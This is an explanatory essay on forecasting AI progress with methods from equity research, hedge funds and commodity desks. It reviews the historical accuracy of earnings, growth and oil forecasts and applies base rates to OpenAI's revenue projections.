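# Forecasting AI progress with the methods of equity analysts, hedge funds and commodity desks

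## How analysts, hedge funds and commodity desks forecast, and what there is to forecast in AI

Forecasting AI progress means predicting, with numbers and dates, how much hardware companies will install, what AI systems will be able to do, how many people will use them and what they will pay. Much of this work has come from AI researchers and from forecasting tournaments, where volunteers assign probabilities to possible outcomes and organisers score them once the outcomes are known. People in finance have been forecasting for longer. Equity analysts predict companies' sales and profits. Commodity desks, the teams at banks and trading houses that follow oil, metals or grain, predict how much of a material the world will produce and use. Hedge funds, which are private investment funds for institutions and wealthy clients, bet on their own predictions.

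The people who publish financial forecasts and the people who bet on them mostly work for different firms. Sell-side analysts work at banks and brokers and publish research for clients. Buy-side investors, at firms such as hedge funds and pension funds, use forecasts to invest the money they manage.

### The company model and the consensus estimate

An equity analyst's main tool is the company model, a spreadsheet that turns assumptions about a business into future accounts and then into a value for its shares. The model starts with revenue, which CFA Institute's *Company Analysis* teaches trainee analysts to forecast in two ways. They can work bottom-up, splitting revenue by product line or segment and forecasting volumes and prices for each, or top-down, starting from the size of the whole market and the company's likely share of it.

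Take an invented chipmaker. The analyst expects it to sell 1 million AI chips at $25,000 each and 20 million gaming cards at $250, which makes $25 billion plus $5 billion, or $30 billion of revenue. Margins come next. If manufacturing costs 40% of revenue, $18 billion remains as gross profit. Research, sales and administration cost another $6 billion, which leaves $12 billion of operating profit, and interest and tax take $2 billion of that. The last $10 billion, spread over 1 billion shares, is $10 a share. To get from earnings to value, the analyst picks a multiple: the number of dollars investors pay for each dollar of yearly earnings at similar companies. At 20 times earnings the share is worth $200. (The main alternative adds up the cash the company will produce in all future years, counting later cash for less.)

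The model is most useful when an assumption changes. Suppose the company sells 10% more AI chips. Revenue rises by $2.5 billion, about 8%, but research and administration costs stay the same, so operating profit rises by $1.5 billion, or 12.5%. Because of this effect, which analysts call operating leverage, a modest percentage error in forecasting unit sales leads to a larger percentage error in forecasting profit.

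Data vendors average the published sell-side forecasts for each company to produce the consensus estimate, which is usually what a newspaper means when it reports that a company "beat expectations". The consensus can be less reliable than it looks. In *Best Practices for Equity Research Analysts*, James Valentine, who spent years as an analyst at Morgan Stanley, lists several problems to check for. The consensus for periods two or three years out may be based on only a handful of estimates, and some analysts include items that others leave out. Estimates also become outdated, because analysts revise them after a company reports its quarter and then often change little for two months, while investors' unpublished expectations continue to shift. Even so, Valentine advises analysts whose forecast is far from consensus to start by assuming that their own forecast is wrong.

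### A view that differs from the price

A correct forecast earns a buy-side investor no extra return if everyone else already shares it, because they have already traded on it. The hedge fund manager Michael Steinhardt looked for what he called a "variant perception". In a passage of his memoir reprinted in *Michael Steinhardt* (Hopkins, 2021), he defines this as a well-founded view "meaningfully different from market consensus", and he treats knowing what the market expects as just as important as knowing the company.

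Analysts can estimate what the market expects by running the company model backwards. Expectations Investing, the website for a method by Alfred Rappaport and Michael Mauboussin, describes how investors can start from the share price, estimate the performance it implies, and then judge how likely the market is to revise that view. If the invented chipmaker trades at $240 and investors still pay 20 times earnings, the price implies earnings of $12 a share. With the same cost and tax rates, that requires sales of about 1.16 million AI chips, and an investor can research whether that number is too high. But $240 is also consistent with sales of 1 million chips and a multiple of 24, so the price alone isn't enough to identify the sales forecast behind it.

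An analyst who knows a company very well can build a model that gets every detail of the company right but rests on a wrong assumption about the world outside it. In CFA Institute's *The Five Dimensions of Variant Perception* (2015), the former fund manager Ron Rimkus describes an analyst who, in early 2007, recommended keeping shares in Ambac, a company that guaranteed bonds. The analyst could recite the details of its guarantees from memory, but had no idea how the numbers would change in a different housing market. Ambac looked cheap, trading at about nine times earnings when the wider market traded at about 17, but house prices had been falling since July 2006. Rimkus sold in the low $80s, and within about three years the shares were worth pennies. This is a single account by someone who came out of it well, and Rimkus admits he did not foresee the size of the crisis.

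*Variant Perceptions and Betting Against the Consensus* (2007) quotes from the memoir the four things Steinhardt wanted in a two-minute pitch: the idea, the consensus view, the variant perception, and a trigger event. The trigger, or catalyst, is whatever will make other investors change their minds, preferably with a date. Fortune (2026) reported a hedge fund manager's case for companies that equip drug factories. His catalyst was that drugmakers moving production back to the United States would have to buy equipment, and he expected the spending to start showing up in earnings within three to six months. Timing matters because investors can lose as much money by being early as by being wrong. Valentine recalls that by mid-1998 many people could show that technology stocks were overvalued, but that acting on this would have lost money for another 18 months.

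A careful investor also writes down what would make them sell. Livewire Markets' *The Selling Blind Spot* recommends doing this before buying, arguing that nobody thinks objectively about a stock afterward. Its example is Class, a software company whose stock the investor bought in 2016 because it was winning over two thirds of new customers for cloud products in its market. A thesis that specific practically states when to sell, since a fall in that proportion would remove the reason for owning the stock. The written record also stops the investor from remembering a different forecast later.

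### Supply, demand and stocks

Commodity forecasters base their view of the price on a supply-demand balance, an account of how much of a commodity they expect to be produced, used and held in stock. The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) publishes one for each major crop every month. The figures below for American wheat, in millions of bushels, come from USDA's *World Agricultural Supply and Demand Estimates* (2025). Small mismatches are due to rounding.

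| | 2024/25 estimate | 2025/26 forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Stocks at start of year | 696 | 851 |
| Production | 1,979 | 1,985 |
| Imports | 149 | 120 |
| **Total supply** | 2,824 | 2,955 |
| Domestic use | 1,148 | 1,154 |
| Exports | 826 | 900 |
| **Total use** | 1,974 | 2,054 |
| Stocks at end of year | 851 | 901 |
| End stocks as share of use | 43.1% | 43.9% |
| Average farm price per bushel | $5.52 | $5.00 |

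The line to watch is usually end stocks as a share of use. When it is low, a bad harvest leaves buyers competing for little grain, and prices tend to rise. For the next year, USDA's *World Agricultural Supply and Demand Estimates* (2026) forecasts the smallest American wheat crop since 1970, a 20% drop in end stocks and a price of $6.30. But the price doesn't depend only on this ratio. In the table, the ratio barely changes and the price still drops by about 9%, probably because USDA expected the world harvest to grow by 28 million tons and wheat is traded internationally.

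USDA's *FAQs and Resources* explains that the balance may include a "residual" line to make known uses add up to supply, so some of its apparent precision comes from bookkeeping. The department's price forecasts are also based partly on futures prices (prices agreed today for later delivery), so they are not a fully independent check on the market.

Oil is harder because nobody can see every storage tank. The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) estimates the change in world stocks by subtracting demand from supply. In February 2026, EIA (2026) expected production to keep exceeding demand and Brent crude, the main international benchmark, to average $58 a barrel that year. War then cut off much of the Middle East's exports, and by October EIA's *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2026) forecast a 2026 average of $96. The method was sound both times, but the supply figure had changed by millions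 of barrels a day.

Analysts check such sums against the stocks they can observe, and the two can conflict for a while. Johnston (2026), in *Global Oil Data Deck (November 2026)*, found a modest overall deficit through September, with steep falls in onshore tanks and a large build-up at sea. The International Energy Agency counted a rise of 52 million barrels in observed stocks for October, according to Xinhua's *Global oil market expected to return to surplus in Q4* (2026).

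### Base rates, calibration and the Brier score

All the methods so far reason from the details of one company or one market, which psychologists call the inside view. Taking the outside view means setting those details aside and looking at how similar cases turned out. Those cases are the reference class, and the base rate is how often the outcome occurred among them. The standard handbook for investors is *The Base Rate Book*, which Mauboussin and two colleagues wrote at Credit Suisse in 2016 and which the investing site Moontower summarises. One of its examples is takeovers. Executives planning one talk about how well the two firms fit together, but about 60% of deals fail to create value for the buyer. In another example, eight in ten of the entrepreneurs sampled put their own chance of success at 70% or more, although about half of new businesses fail within five years.

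The handbook's recommendation is to blend the two views, leaning on the inside view where skill decides the outcome and on the outside view where luck does. For quantities like sales growth there is a simple formula. If *r* is the correlation between one period's growth and the next, and growth rates are about equally spread out in both periods, then

forecast = average + *r* × (current value − average).

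If companies in the reference class grow by 8% a year on average, this one is growing by 28%, and *r* is 0.3, the forecast is 8 + 0.3 × (28 − 8), or 14%. The method depends on choosing a sensible reference class, and people dispute which one is right for a company like OpenAI.

Probability forecasts have to be scored differently, because a 70% forecast isn't wrong just because the event doesn't happen. One test is calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. About 70% of the events that a well-calibrated forecaster rates at 70% happen. Calibration isn't enough by itself, because someone who always gives the base rate can be perfectly calibrated without telling anyone anything new.

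The Brier score also rewards forecasters for giving higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't. It is the average squared gap between the probability and the outcome, with 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that didn't. Suppose an analyst gives a 90% chance that a company will raise its spending plans, 60% that a rival will do the same, and 20% that there will be a chip shortage. If only the first happens, the squared gaps are 0.01, 0.36 and 0.04, and their average is about 0.14. Zero is perfect, and answering 50% to everything scores 0.25. (Some authors add up the squared gaps for both "yes" and "no", which doubles every score.) Mauboussin and Callahan (2024) list Brier scores alongside documentation and variant perception as ways for investors to get feedback on their decisions.

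Track records are a poor way to judge forecasts of rare events. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*, an essay from a member of the forecasting group Samotsvety, gives the example of a catastrophe with a true probability of 2% a year. Until it strikes, a forecaster who says 0% every year has the better record. Even over fifty years with one catastrophe, the forecaster who said 2% has an average Brier score of 0.0196, against 0.0200 for the one who said 0% (lower is better). The score barely distinguishes someone who understood the danger from someone who ignored it.

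### Three kinds of question about AI

**Inputs** are what companies put into building and running AI: chips, electric power and money. Money is the easiest to track, because listed companies such as Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta report their capital expenditure (capex) every quarter. Capex is spending on long-lived assets, and it now goes largely into data centres and chips. The chipmaker Nvidia also reports its data-centre sales quarterly. Energy agencies and research groups such as Epoch AI publish estimates of chip numbers and power capacity less regularly. Even for inputs, the units can be unclear. *Hurdles* finds ambiguity in both parts of a popular measure, computing operations per dollar. Operations vary in numerical precision, and dollars can return to the companies that invested them, as when the AI company Inflection raises $1 billion from Nvidia and Microsoft and pays them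 $1 billion for chips and data centres.

**Capabilities** are what AI systems can do. Developers publish scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems, when they release a model, and outside groups run their own tests. One of these groups, METR, estimates a system's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks it completes at a given success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled person. Results come out with new models rather than on a fixed schedule, and a benchmark stops being informative once most models solve it. The questions people care about most are the vaguest. Misha Yagudin, who contributed early ideas to *Hurdles*, knew of at least five ways to define "human-level" AI for a forecasting question.

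**Deployment** covers use and revenue. Listed companies report revenue quarterly, though many fold AI into a larger segment. Unlisted companies don't have to publish quarterly revenue, and their figures tend to come out through announcements and press leaks, often as a run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year ($1 billion in a month becomes $12 billion). Government statisticians and private pollsters survey how many businesses and people use AI. The effect of that use on jobs is much harder to count. *Hurdles* gives the example of a restaurant designed from scratch around machines, which automates no existing waiter's job.

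Financial forecasters can rely on four things that may or may not be there for questions like these.

1. **Frequent feedback.** An analyst who follows 15 companies gets 60 sets of quarterly results a year to learn from. A forecast about AI in 2036 gets one result, in 2036, and habits that pay off over three months, such as expecting little change, may be bad ones over ten years.
2. **Agreed measurements.** Accounting rules fix what counts as revenue, and USDA finishes its crop report in a locked area and releases it to everyone at noon.
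3. **Many comparable cases.** Thousands of companies have left decades of accounts from which to take base rates. Few have ever trained a leading AI model.
4. **A price that sums up other people's views.** A share price or a futures price gives the forecaster something to disagree with and a standard to beat. Investors can trade Nvidia's shares all day. For the length of task an AI system will manage in two years, the nearest thing is a question on a prediction market, if somebody has written one.

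## How accurate financial and commodity forecasts are in their own markets

The outcomes that equity analysts and commodity forecasters predict become known often, so researchers can check many of their forecasts. The usual minimum standard is the no-change forecast, the prediction that a quantity will stay the same. If a company earned $3 a share last year, the no-change forecast is $3 for both this year and the year after next. Anyone can make this forecast in a few seconds, so a forecaster who does research ought to beat it.

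### Earnings up to three years ahead

By the late 1980s most accounting researchers believed that analysts beat the no-change forecast, but the studies behind that belief were small and concentrated on large, stable companies. One of the most extensive, by Fried and Givoly in 1982, covered 424 firms and found an average error of 16.4% for analysts and 20.3% for the no-change forecast. *A re-examination of analysts’ superiority over time-series forecasts of annual earnings* (Bradshaw, Drake and colleagues, 2010) repeated the comparison for more than 10,000 firms between 1983 and 2008.

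They took the consensus estimate from each of the 36 months before a company announced its earnings for a given year. For each month they also made a no-change forecast, using the company's earnings from one, two or three years earlier. They divided the errors of both forecasts by the share price to make companies comparable. For example, if the analysts are wrong by $1 on a $50 share and the no-change forecast is wrong by $2, the errors are 2% and 4% of the price, and the analysts lead by 2 percentage points.

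| Months before the announcement | Age of the earnings in the no-change forecast | Analysts' average lead, in % of share price |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 year | 2.82 |
| 11 | 1 year | 0.35 |
| 21 | 2 years | 0.03 |
| 23 | 2 years | −0.14 |
| 24 | 3 years | 0.66 |
| 35 | 3 years | −0.41 |

Analysts are much more accurate than the no-change forecast in the last month, when they have already seen three of the year's four quarterly results. Eleven months out, most of that lead is gone, and at 22 and 23 months the no-change forecast is slightly more accurate. Analysts lead again at 24 months only because the no-change forecast switches to older earnings, while analysts already know most of the following year's results. When Bradshaw and colleagues based the no-change forecast on the latest four quarters instead, the analysts' biggest lead fell from 2.82% of the share price to 0.62%. With that change,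 the no-change forecast was at least as accurate as the analysts three years ahead in almost every month.

This is a poor result for analysts, because the no-change forecast has the obvious flaw of leaving out earnings growth, which usually makes it too low. Analysts' forecasts were usually too high, and the overestimates were larger at longer horizons.

Analysts did worse than average with small and young companies. For small firms, the no-change forecast was better by almost 1.5% of the share price at 23 months. For firms in their first year in the database, it was better by 0.56% at 23 months and by 1.16% at 35 months. For firms that had been there at least five years, analysts were ahead by 0.03% at 23 months and behind by 0.12% at 35 months. The no-change forecast was also better, by 0.69% at 35 months, in the third of cases where analysts predicted the largest changes in earnings. Analysts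 kept a small lead where they predicted the smallest changes. Many AI companies are young and have forecasts of very large changes, so these results are probably a better guide to AI than the average is.

In the published version of the paper, Bradshaw, Drake and colleagues (2012) added a third method, a simple extrapolation of the analysts' forecast for one year ahead. On average, it predicted earnings two and three years ahead more accurately than either the no-change forecast or the analysts' own longer forecasts. So analysts do know something useful about the coming year.

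### Growth over five and ten years

Investors who pay a high price for a fast-growing company are betting that its growth will last. *The Level and Persistence of Growth Rates* (Chan, Karceski and Lakonishok, 2003) tested how often it does by counting the American listed companies that grew faster than the median company for several years in a row. The data covered 1951 to 1998, with about 2,900 companies in an average year. If growth in one year were unrelated to growth in the next, each company would have a one in two chance of beating the median each year, and about 3.1% would do so five years running (0.5⁵).

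Sales growth stayed above the median for five years in a row at 6.3% of companies, twice the share expected by chance. For profits the figure was 3.0%, or 57 companies, compared with 59 expected by chance. Over ten years, 0.9% of companies kept their sales growth above the median, compared with 0.1% expected by chance. For profits, 0.2% did so, which is two companies when chance would predict one. Chan and colleagues suggest that sales growth lasts longer because managers can sustain it by cutting prices, opening stores or offering easier credit, all of which can reduce profit margins.

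Technology and drug companies were only a partial exception. Their sales growth was even more persistent, with 8.5% beating the median five years in a row, but only 4.1% did so for profits, or 14 companies instead of the expected 10. Even these figures may overstate persistence, because the median included slow-growing companies such as utilities and the count left out companies that disappeared during the period.

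Fund managers' records raise the same problem of telling skill from luck. Suppose 1,000 managers have no skill and each has an even chance of beating the market in any year. About 31 of them will beat it five years running, and on average one will do it for ten. Investors are most likely to hear about those managers. A streak is good evidence of skill only if there are more streaks than luck would produce, which was not the case for profit growth. All investors together own the whole market, so their average return before costs is the market's return, and managers as a group can beat it only if other investors earn less than the market. Fees make it harder for managers to beat the market after costs.

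Analysts also publish long-term growth forecasts, usually for the next three to five years. For 1982 to 1998, Chan and colleagues sorted companies into five groups by these forecasts and tracked their subsequent profits. All the figures below are medians in percent, and the growth rates are per year.

| Group, by analysts' forecast | Forecast growth | Actual growth, first year | Actual growth, five years | Dividend yield |
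|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 6.0 | 5.1 | 2.0 | 6.0 |
| 2 | 10.2 | 9.5 | 6.5 | 3.4 |
| 3 | 12.3 | 10.1 | 6.5 | 2.7 |
| 4 | 15.1 | 12.0 | 8.0 | 1.5 |
| 5 (highest) | 22.4 | 18.3 | 9.5 | 0.1 |

Analysts ranked companies' growth roughly correctly, and their forecasts were fairly close for the first year. Over five years, however, the top group grew by 9.5% a year, when analysts had predicted 22.4%. The gap between the top and bottom groups was 7.5 percentage points, compared with a predicted 16.4. Anyone using such forecasts should therefore lower them overall and also reduce the differences between companies by more than half.

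Dividend yields, which newspapers print, could have predicted most of the remaining 7.5 points. A company that pays low dividends keeps more money to invest in growth, and the two groups' dividend yields differed by 5.9 points. The 9.5% is probably too high as well, because it covers only companies that survived. About 38% of the companies in the top group that survived the first year were gone by the fifth, compared with 23% in the middle group.

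Share prices did no better at picking out the future winners. One measure of how cheap a share is compares the company's value in its own accounts with its value on the stock market. For the tenth of companies whose profits went on to grow fastest over five years, this ratio started at 0.88, and it averaged 0.69 for the rest, so investors had valued the future winners *less* highly. Five years later the winners' ratio was 0.56. Investors paid up for the growth once it had happened. (Some of these companies had simply started from unusually low profits, which makes growth look spectacular and shares look unattractive.)

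Chan and colleagues combined nine predictors in one statistical model, including past sales growth, share valuations, research spending and analysts' forecasts. The model explained about 12% of the differences between companies in five-year sales growth but only 3% to 4% of the differences in profit growth. According to The Evidence-Based Investor, an investing website, Chingono and Obenshain found a similar pattern, with analysts' errors growing down the income statement from sales to profits. Operating leverage magnifies the effect of sales errors on profit forecasts, and errors in cost forecasts add to the total.

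### Why analysts are too optimistic

Conflicts of interest are the best-known explanation. An optimistic forecast from a sell-side analyst can encourage clients to trade, which earns the broker commission, and can help the bank win advisory work from the company concerned. Chan and colleagues thought the ties between research and investment banking were looser outside the United States. As evidence that such ties matter, they point out that in mid-2001 analysts predicted long-term growth of about 18% a year for American companies, but only 11% for companies of about the same size elsewhere. I'd be wary of relying on that comparison, since American companies may have had better prospects.

 

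Da and Warachka (2011) also find that analysts' incentives make them slower to include new information in their long-term forecasts. Analysts can easily be optimistic in a five-year forecast because nobody can check it for a long time.

Honest misjudgement could produce the same numbers. People tend to notice evidence that fits what they already believe, and an analyst who has watched a company grow quickly for years may expect that growth to continue. Chan and colleagues' data can't distinguish misjudgement from self-interest, but the forecasts were clearly optimistic. The median forecast was for growth of 14.5% a year and the median outcome was about 9%, even though the outcomes included more small companies, which tend to grow faster.

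Even if analysts are too optimistic in general, they can still be right about which companies deserve higher forecasts. In *Are Analysts Really Too Optimistic?*, Michel and Pandes (2012) ranked companies by how high their analysts forecast relative to their peers. The consensus earnings forecast was 30% more accurate for the top fifth of companies than for the bottom fifth, and higher-ranked companies also had better share returns.

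Analysts have a reason to herd, or stay close to one another's forecasts, because one who is wrong alone has more to explain than one who is wrong with everybody else. Herding reduces the benefit of averaging forecasts, which only helps if their errors differ. Suppose 20 analysts each have a typical error of 10%. If their errors are independent, the typical error of the average forecast is 10% divided by the square root of 20, or about 2.2%. If the correlation between any two analysts' errors is 0.5, the typical error of the average is about 7.2%, and adding more analysts barely helps. Valentine's advice to distrust a forecast far from consensus makes sense for one analyst, but if all of them follow it, the consensus contains fewer independent opinions.

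The long-term growth forecasts had errors in common, since their average was still several points too high. Analysts may have copied each other, but they would also err together if they had the same incentives or were all impressed by the same past growth.

### Oil prices

Central banks have often used oil futures prices to forecast the oil price. In *What Do We Learn from the Price of Crude Oil Futures?*, Alquist and Kilian (2010) tested how accurate these forecasts were from January 1991 to February 2007. They also tested a monthly survey of private forecasters, which covered more than 100 firms at first and about 70 later. For each method, they averaged the squared errors and divided the result by the same figure for a no-change forecast, which assumes that the price will stay at today's level. A ratio above 1 means that the method was less accurate than the no-change forecast.

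| Months ahead | Futures price | Survey of forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.02 | – |
| 3 | 0.97 | 1.57 |
| 6 | 1.07 | – |
| 9 | 1.16 | – |
| 12 | 1.17 | 1.64 |

The differences between futures and the no-change forecast are not statistically significant, which suggests that futures prices were no better. The professionals surveyed were much less accurate. A year ahead, the no-change forecast missed by an average of $5.89 a barrel, and the survey missed by about 18% more. Oil rose by about $2.50 over an average twelve months in this period, while the survey's bias implies that the forecasters expected an average fall of more than $2.

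*Futures prices are useful predictors of the spot price of crude oil*, by Ellwanger and Snudden, finds that when the test period extends past 2014, futures are significantly more accurate than the no-change forecast at horizons from one to five years. Trading in long-dated contracts had grown by then. Alquist and Kilian didn't test horizons beyond a year because there was so little trading in those contracts during their period.

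Ellwanger and Snudden also predicted the average price for a month from futures prices on the last day of the previous month. One month ahead, the squared error was 40% lower than that of a no-change forecast, which used the previous month's average price. Part of that gain probably comes from fresher information, because the previous month's average is already about two weeks old by the end of the month. The choice of no-change forecast can matter as much as the choice of method, as it did for the analysts' earnings forecasts.

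Accuracy also varies by commodity. Chinn and Coibion (2014) found that futures predicted price changes better for energy and farm products than for metals. Futures prices reflect more than a forecast, such as a risk premium, so there is no reason to expect them to predict equally well for every commodity. None of these methods can do much to anticipate a war like the one that threw off EIA's oil forecast in 2026.

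### Energy use and the growth of solar power

EIA is unusually open about its forecast errors. Its *Annual Energy Outlook 2022 Retrospective* (2022) compares the main projection in each yearly outlook since 1994 with what happened. The electricity generation figures below start with the 2007 outlook, and prices are adjusted for inflation.

| Quantity | Average error | Share of projections that were too high |
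|---|---|---|
| Electricity sales | 7.4% | 70.5% |
| Total energy consumption | 9.2% | 81.3% |
| Coal price for power plants | 20.5% | 42.2% |
| Imported crude oil price | 45.6% | 32.8% |
| Natural gas price for power plants | 46.9% | 57.8% |
| Wind generation | 29.4% | 16.2% |
| Solar generation | 46.2% | 19.9% |
| Coal generation | 48.8% | 97.8% |

EIA projected consumption far better than prices. Cars, appliances and industrial machines are expensive and last for years, so their total energy use can't change quickly. The mix of fuels supplying that energy can change much faster, so projections for a single fuel can be badly wrong, as they were for coal. EIA's later review, *AEO Retrospective 2025* (2026), explains that cheap shale gas displaced coal in the mid-2010s and that environmental rules added to the decline in the 2020s. EIA also missed a change in oil trade. Every outlook from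 1998 to 2018 showed the United States as a net importer of petroleum through 2020, but it became a net exporter in late 2019.

Solar is the closest precedent here for experts missing an exponential trend. Solar and wind made up less than 1% of American generation through 2007 and 12% by 2021, and about four in five of EIA's solar projections were too low. This was partly because the main projection assumes that current laws stay in place and that tax credits end on schedule, while Congress extended the wind and solar credits several times. Poor data on small rooftop systems before 2014 also contributed. EIA describes the main projection as what would happen under given assumptions. Its 2026 outlook makes this clearer by renaming the main case the "Counterfactual Baseline", as Synapse Energy's *AEO 2026 shows the growing importance of electricity affordability across the economy* notes.

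But exponential growth is easy to underestimate even without such assumptions. Suppose a hypothetical technology has an output of 100 units and is growing by 30% a year, so that it grew by 23 units last year. A forecaster who expects another 23 units every year will predict 123 for next year, when the true figure is 130. That error is only 5%, so it is unlikely to make anyone change the method. It also gives little warning that the same method will be 42% too low after five years, when the forecast is 215 and the true figure is 371.

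Forecasters can also overestimate growth. Analysts who expected fast-growing companies to keep growing fast usually forecast too high, because competitors moved in and reduced profits. Solar output, however, kept compounding for years while governments renewed their support. These two records support opposite predictions about whether rapid growth in something new will continue.

Forecasts of slow-moving totals stay accurate for surprisingly long periods. The standard deviation of EIA's errors for electricity sales was 1.6% one year after the first projection year and 8.6% after ten. Its forecasts of the price of imported crude were much less accurate, with a one-standard-deviation error of a factor of about 1.2 after one year and 2.2 after ten. Company forecasts are useful over a much shorter period. Analysts' earnings forecasts are useful for the coming year, especially for large, established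 companies, but beyond about two years they predict profits little or no better than last year's figure does. Sales growth remains somewhat predictable over five years.

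## OpenAI's revenue forecast against the history of company growth

OpenAI had revenue of $3.7 billion in 2024, and in autumn 2025 it projected $145 billion for 2029. In *Bayes and Base Rates*, Mauboussin and Callahan (2026) compared that projection with the growth of American listed companies since 1950 and found that no company of similar size had grown so fast.

To meet the projection, OpenAI would have to multiply its revenue by 39 in five years. The fifth root of 39.2 is about 2.08, so this means average growth of 108% a year. For their reference class, Mauboussin and Callahan took every five-year period that began with a company selling between $2 billion and $5 billion a year, in 2024 dollars. There were 18,897 such periods, from 2,229 companies. Sales grew by an average of 7.0% a year, with a standard deviation of 10.6 percentage points. That puts the projection

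(108 − 7.0) / 10.6 = 9.5

standard deviations above the average.

Growth rates don't follow a normal curve, as Mauboussin and Callahan explain in a note. More companies sit close to the average than the curve predicts, and more sit at the extremes. About 0.1% of companies grew by 55% to 60% a year, which is about 19 periods in a sample of this size. A normal curve with the same average and standard deviation predicts 0.05. Because the curve is already wrong by a factor of nearly 400 at that point, there is no reason to trust its estimate that growth as high as 108% has a chance of about one in a billion trillion.

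The figure of 9.5 standard deviations also depends on the choice of scale. Because growth compounds, it is at least as natural to measure it in logarithms, which lowers the figure to just under 7. The normal curve then gives a chance of roughly one in 150 billion, billions of times higher than before, from the same data. A simpler finding is stronger evidence, namely that none of the 18,897 periods had growth of 108% a year.

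### Getting a probability from zero cases

A count of zero is a problem for anyone who wants to revise their estimate later. Bayes' theorem updates a probability by multiplying it by a factor that depends on the new evidence, so a starting probability of zero stays at zero however much revenue OpenAI earns. Mauboussin and Callahan mention two common ways to replace the zero with a small number.

The first is 3/*N*, where *N* is the number of cases. It gives an upper limit on the plausible rate rather than a best guess. If each case has a probability *p* of success, the chance of seeing no successes in *N* independent cases is (1 − *p*)^*N*, which is close to e^(−*Np*). That falls to 5% when *Np* is about 3, so if the true rate were higher than 3/*N*, the chance of seeing at least one success would be above 95%. With 18,897 cases, the limit is 0.016%, or one in 6,299.

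The second is 1/(*N* + 2), which goes back to Laplace. It starts by assuming that every success rate between 0% and 100% is equally likely. After *s* successes in *N* cases, the expected rate is (*s* + 1)/(*N* + 2). With no successes in 18,897 cases, that gives 0.0053%, or one in 18,899.

Both rules require independent cases, and these cases aren't independent. Each company supplies about eight periods on average, and many of them overlap. For example, 2001 to 2006 shares four of its five years with 2002 to 2007. If each of the 2,229 companies counts only once, 3/*N* gives 0.13% and 1/(*N* + 2) gives 0.045%. Mauboussin and Callahan put the probability below 0.1% by either method, but after this correction only 1/(*N* + 2) gives a figure that low.

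### Starting again from 2025

By the time Mauboussin and Callahan published, OpenAI expected sales of about $13 billion for 2025, up about 250%, and had projected $200 billion for 2030. They therefore repeated the exercise from the new starting point. Going from $13 billion to $200 billion in five years takes growth of 72.7% a year. No company grew that fast in any of the nearly 3,700 periods that began with sales of $10 billion to $15 billion. They then widened the class to all companies with at least $6.5 billion in sales, which gave them more than 16,400 periods, and still found no case of such growth.

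They did the same for Oracle, which forecast that its cloud business would grow from $10 billion in fiscal 2025 to $166 billion in fiscal 2030, or 75% a year. No company with sales above $5.6 billion has managed that either. Oracle's case differs in that customers had already signed contracts for much of the revenue, although the customers still have to be able to pay and Oracle still has to finish the data centres. (Mauboussin and Callahan add that large construction projects usually run late or over budget.)

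They give two reasons to put OpenAI's chances above the base rate. The company grew 250% in 2025, and ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, compared with nine for TikTok and 28 for Instagram, though many of ChatGPT's users pay nothing. They also suggest that OpenAI may publish huge plans to frighten competitors out of investing. A projection meant to do that, or to attract investors, may not be the company's best guess.

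They concluded that OpenAI had a "low probability" of meeting its projection. They gave no final number, so nobody can calculate a Brier score for their forecast when the result is known. Ghaffary (2026) reported in *OpenAI forecasts its revenue will top $280 billion in 2030* that by February 2026 the company had raised its projection for 2030 by at least 40%, and meeting it would take growth of about 85% a year from 2025.

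Morgan Stanley's *Bayes and Base Rates 2.0* (May 2026) responds to questions about inflation, the choice of reference class and groundbreaking technologies raised by the first report. It still finds the projections highly improbable by historical standards, but adds that past results don't make them unachievable. Businesses that rely on software and other intangible assets have shown that they can grow fast, which makes OpenAI's projections more plausible. However, there have been many disruptive innovations since 1950, and most of the all-time leaders in sales growth got there by buying other companies. Those acquisitions suggest that the base rate overstates OpenAI's chances, since its plan depends mainly on selling more. Inflation probably has the same effect. The sample sorts companies by size in 2024 dollars but doesn't adjust their growth for inflation, so the high inflation of the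 1970s makes past growth look faster than it was.

In October 2025 Burnham, a researcher at Epoch AI, looked for companies that had grown from $10 billion to $100 billion in sales. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI needs new scaling laws*, only seven American companies had done it within ten years in the past half-century. Tesla and Meta were the fastest, at seven years each, or 39% growth a year, and Google needed ten. OpenAI was planning to go from $13 billion to $100 billion by 2028 or 2029, which would take growth of 97% or 67% a year. Burnham's count is easier to picture than 9.5 standard deviations, but it includes only the successes. A base rate would also require the number of companies that reached $10 billion and then slowed down, as Moderna and Cheniere Energy did.

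### A forecast built from OpenAI's own products

FutureSearch, a forecasting company, took the inside view in May 2025, when OpenAI's run rate was about $8 billion. Its *OpenAI Revenue, Losses, and Profitability in 2026* (2025) splits the business into consumer subscriptions, enterprise subscriptions, AI agents, and sales to developers through OpenAI's programming interface (API).

The median forecast was for OpenAI to reach a revenue run rate of $39 billion by mid-2027. Paying consumers would grow from 15.5 million in January 2025 to 62 million. Enterprise subscriptions would bring in $9 billion, the API $5 billion and agents $3.7 billion, leaving about $21 billion from consumers. FutureSearch checked these numbers against narrower reference classes, such as the subscriber growth of Netflix and Amazon Prime and the revenue of Oracle and Salesforce, so the forecast was partly an outside view.

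The 80% interval ran from $11 billion to $70 billion. At the low end, OpenAI would lose its lead to competitors, more of its staff would leave and it would run short of data centres. At the high end, it would be first to sell agents that could replace customer service staff, software engineers and researchers. In the median scenario, no AI software engineers would be on sale by mid-2027.

OpenAI's run rate passed FutureSearch's median forecast about ten months early. The forecast interval will prove correct if the run rate is still between $11 billion and $70 billion in mid-2027, but a single interval this wide is weak evidence of skill. The reasoning behind the low scenario has already proved partly wrong. In that scenario, OpenAI lost the revenue lead and had a run rate of $11 billion, as though a stronger rival would leave it with little growth. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models,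 did overtake OpenAI, but OpenAI's run rate still rose about sixfold because the market grew enough for both.

### What has happened so far

OpenAI's projection for 2029 cannot be resolved until the company has results for that year. The evidence so far is mostly run rates, which exceed annual revenue when a company is growing quickly. FutureSearch estimated that OpenAI ended 2024 with a run rate of $6 billion, although its revenue for that year was $3.7 billion.

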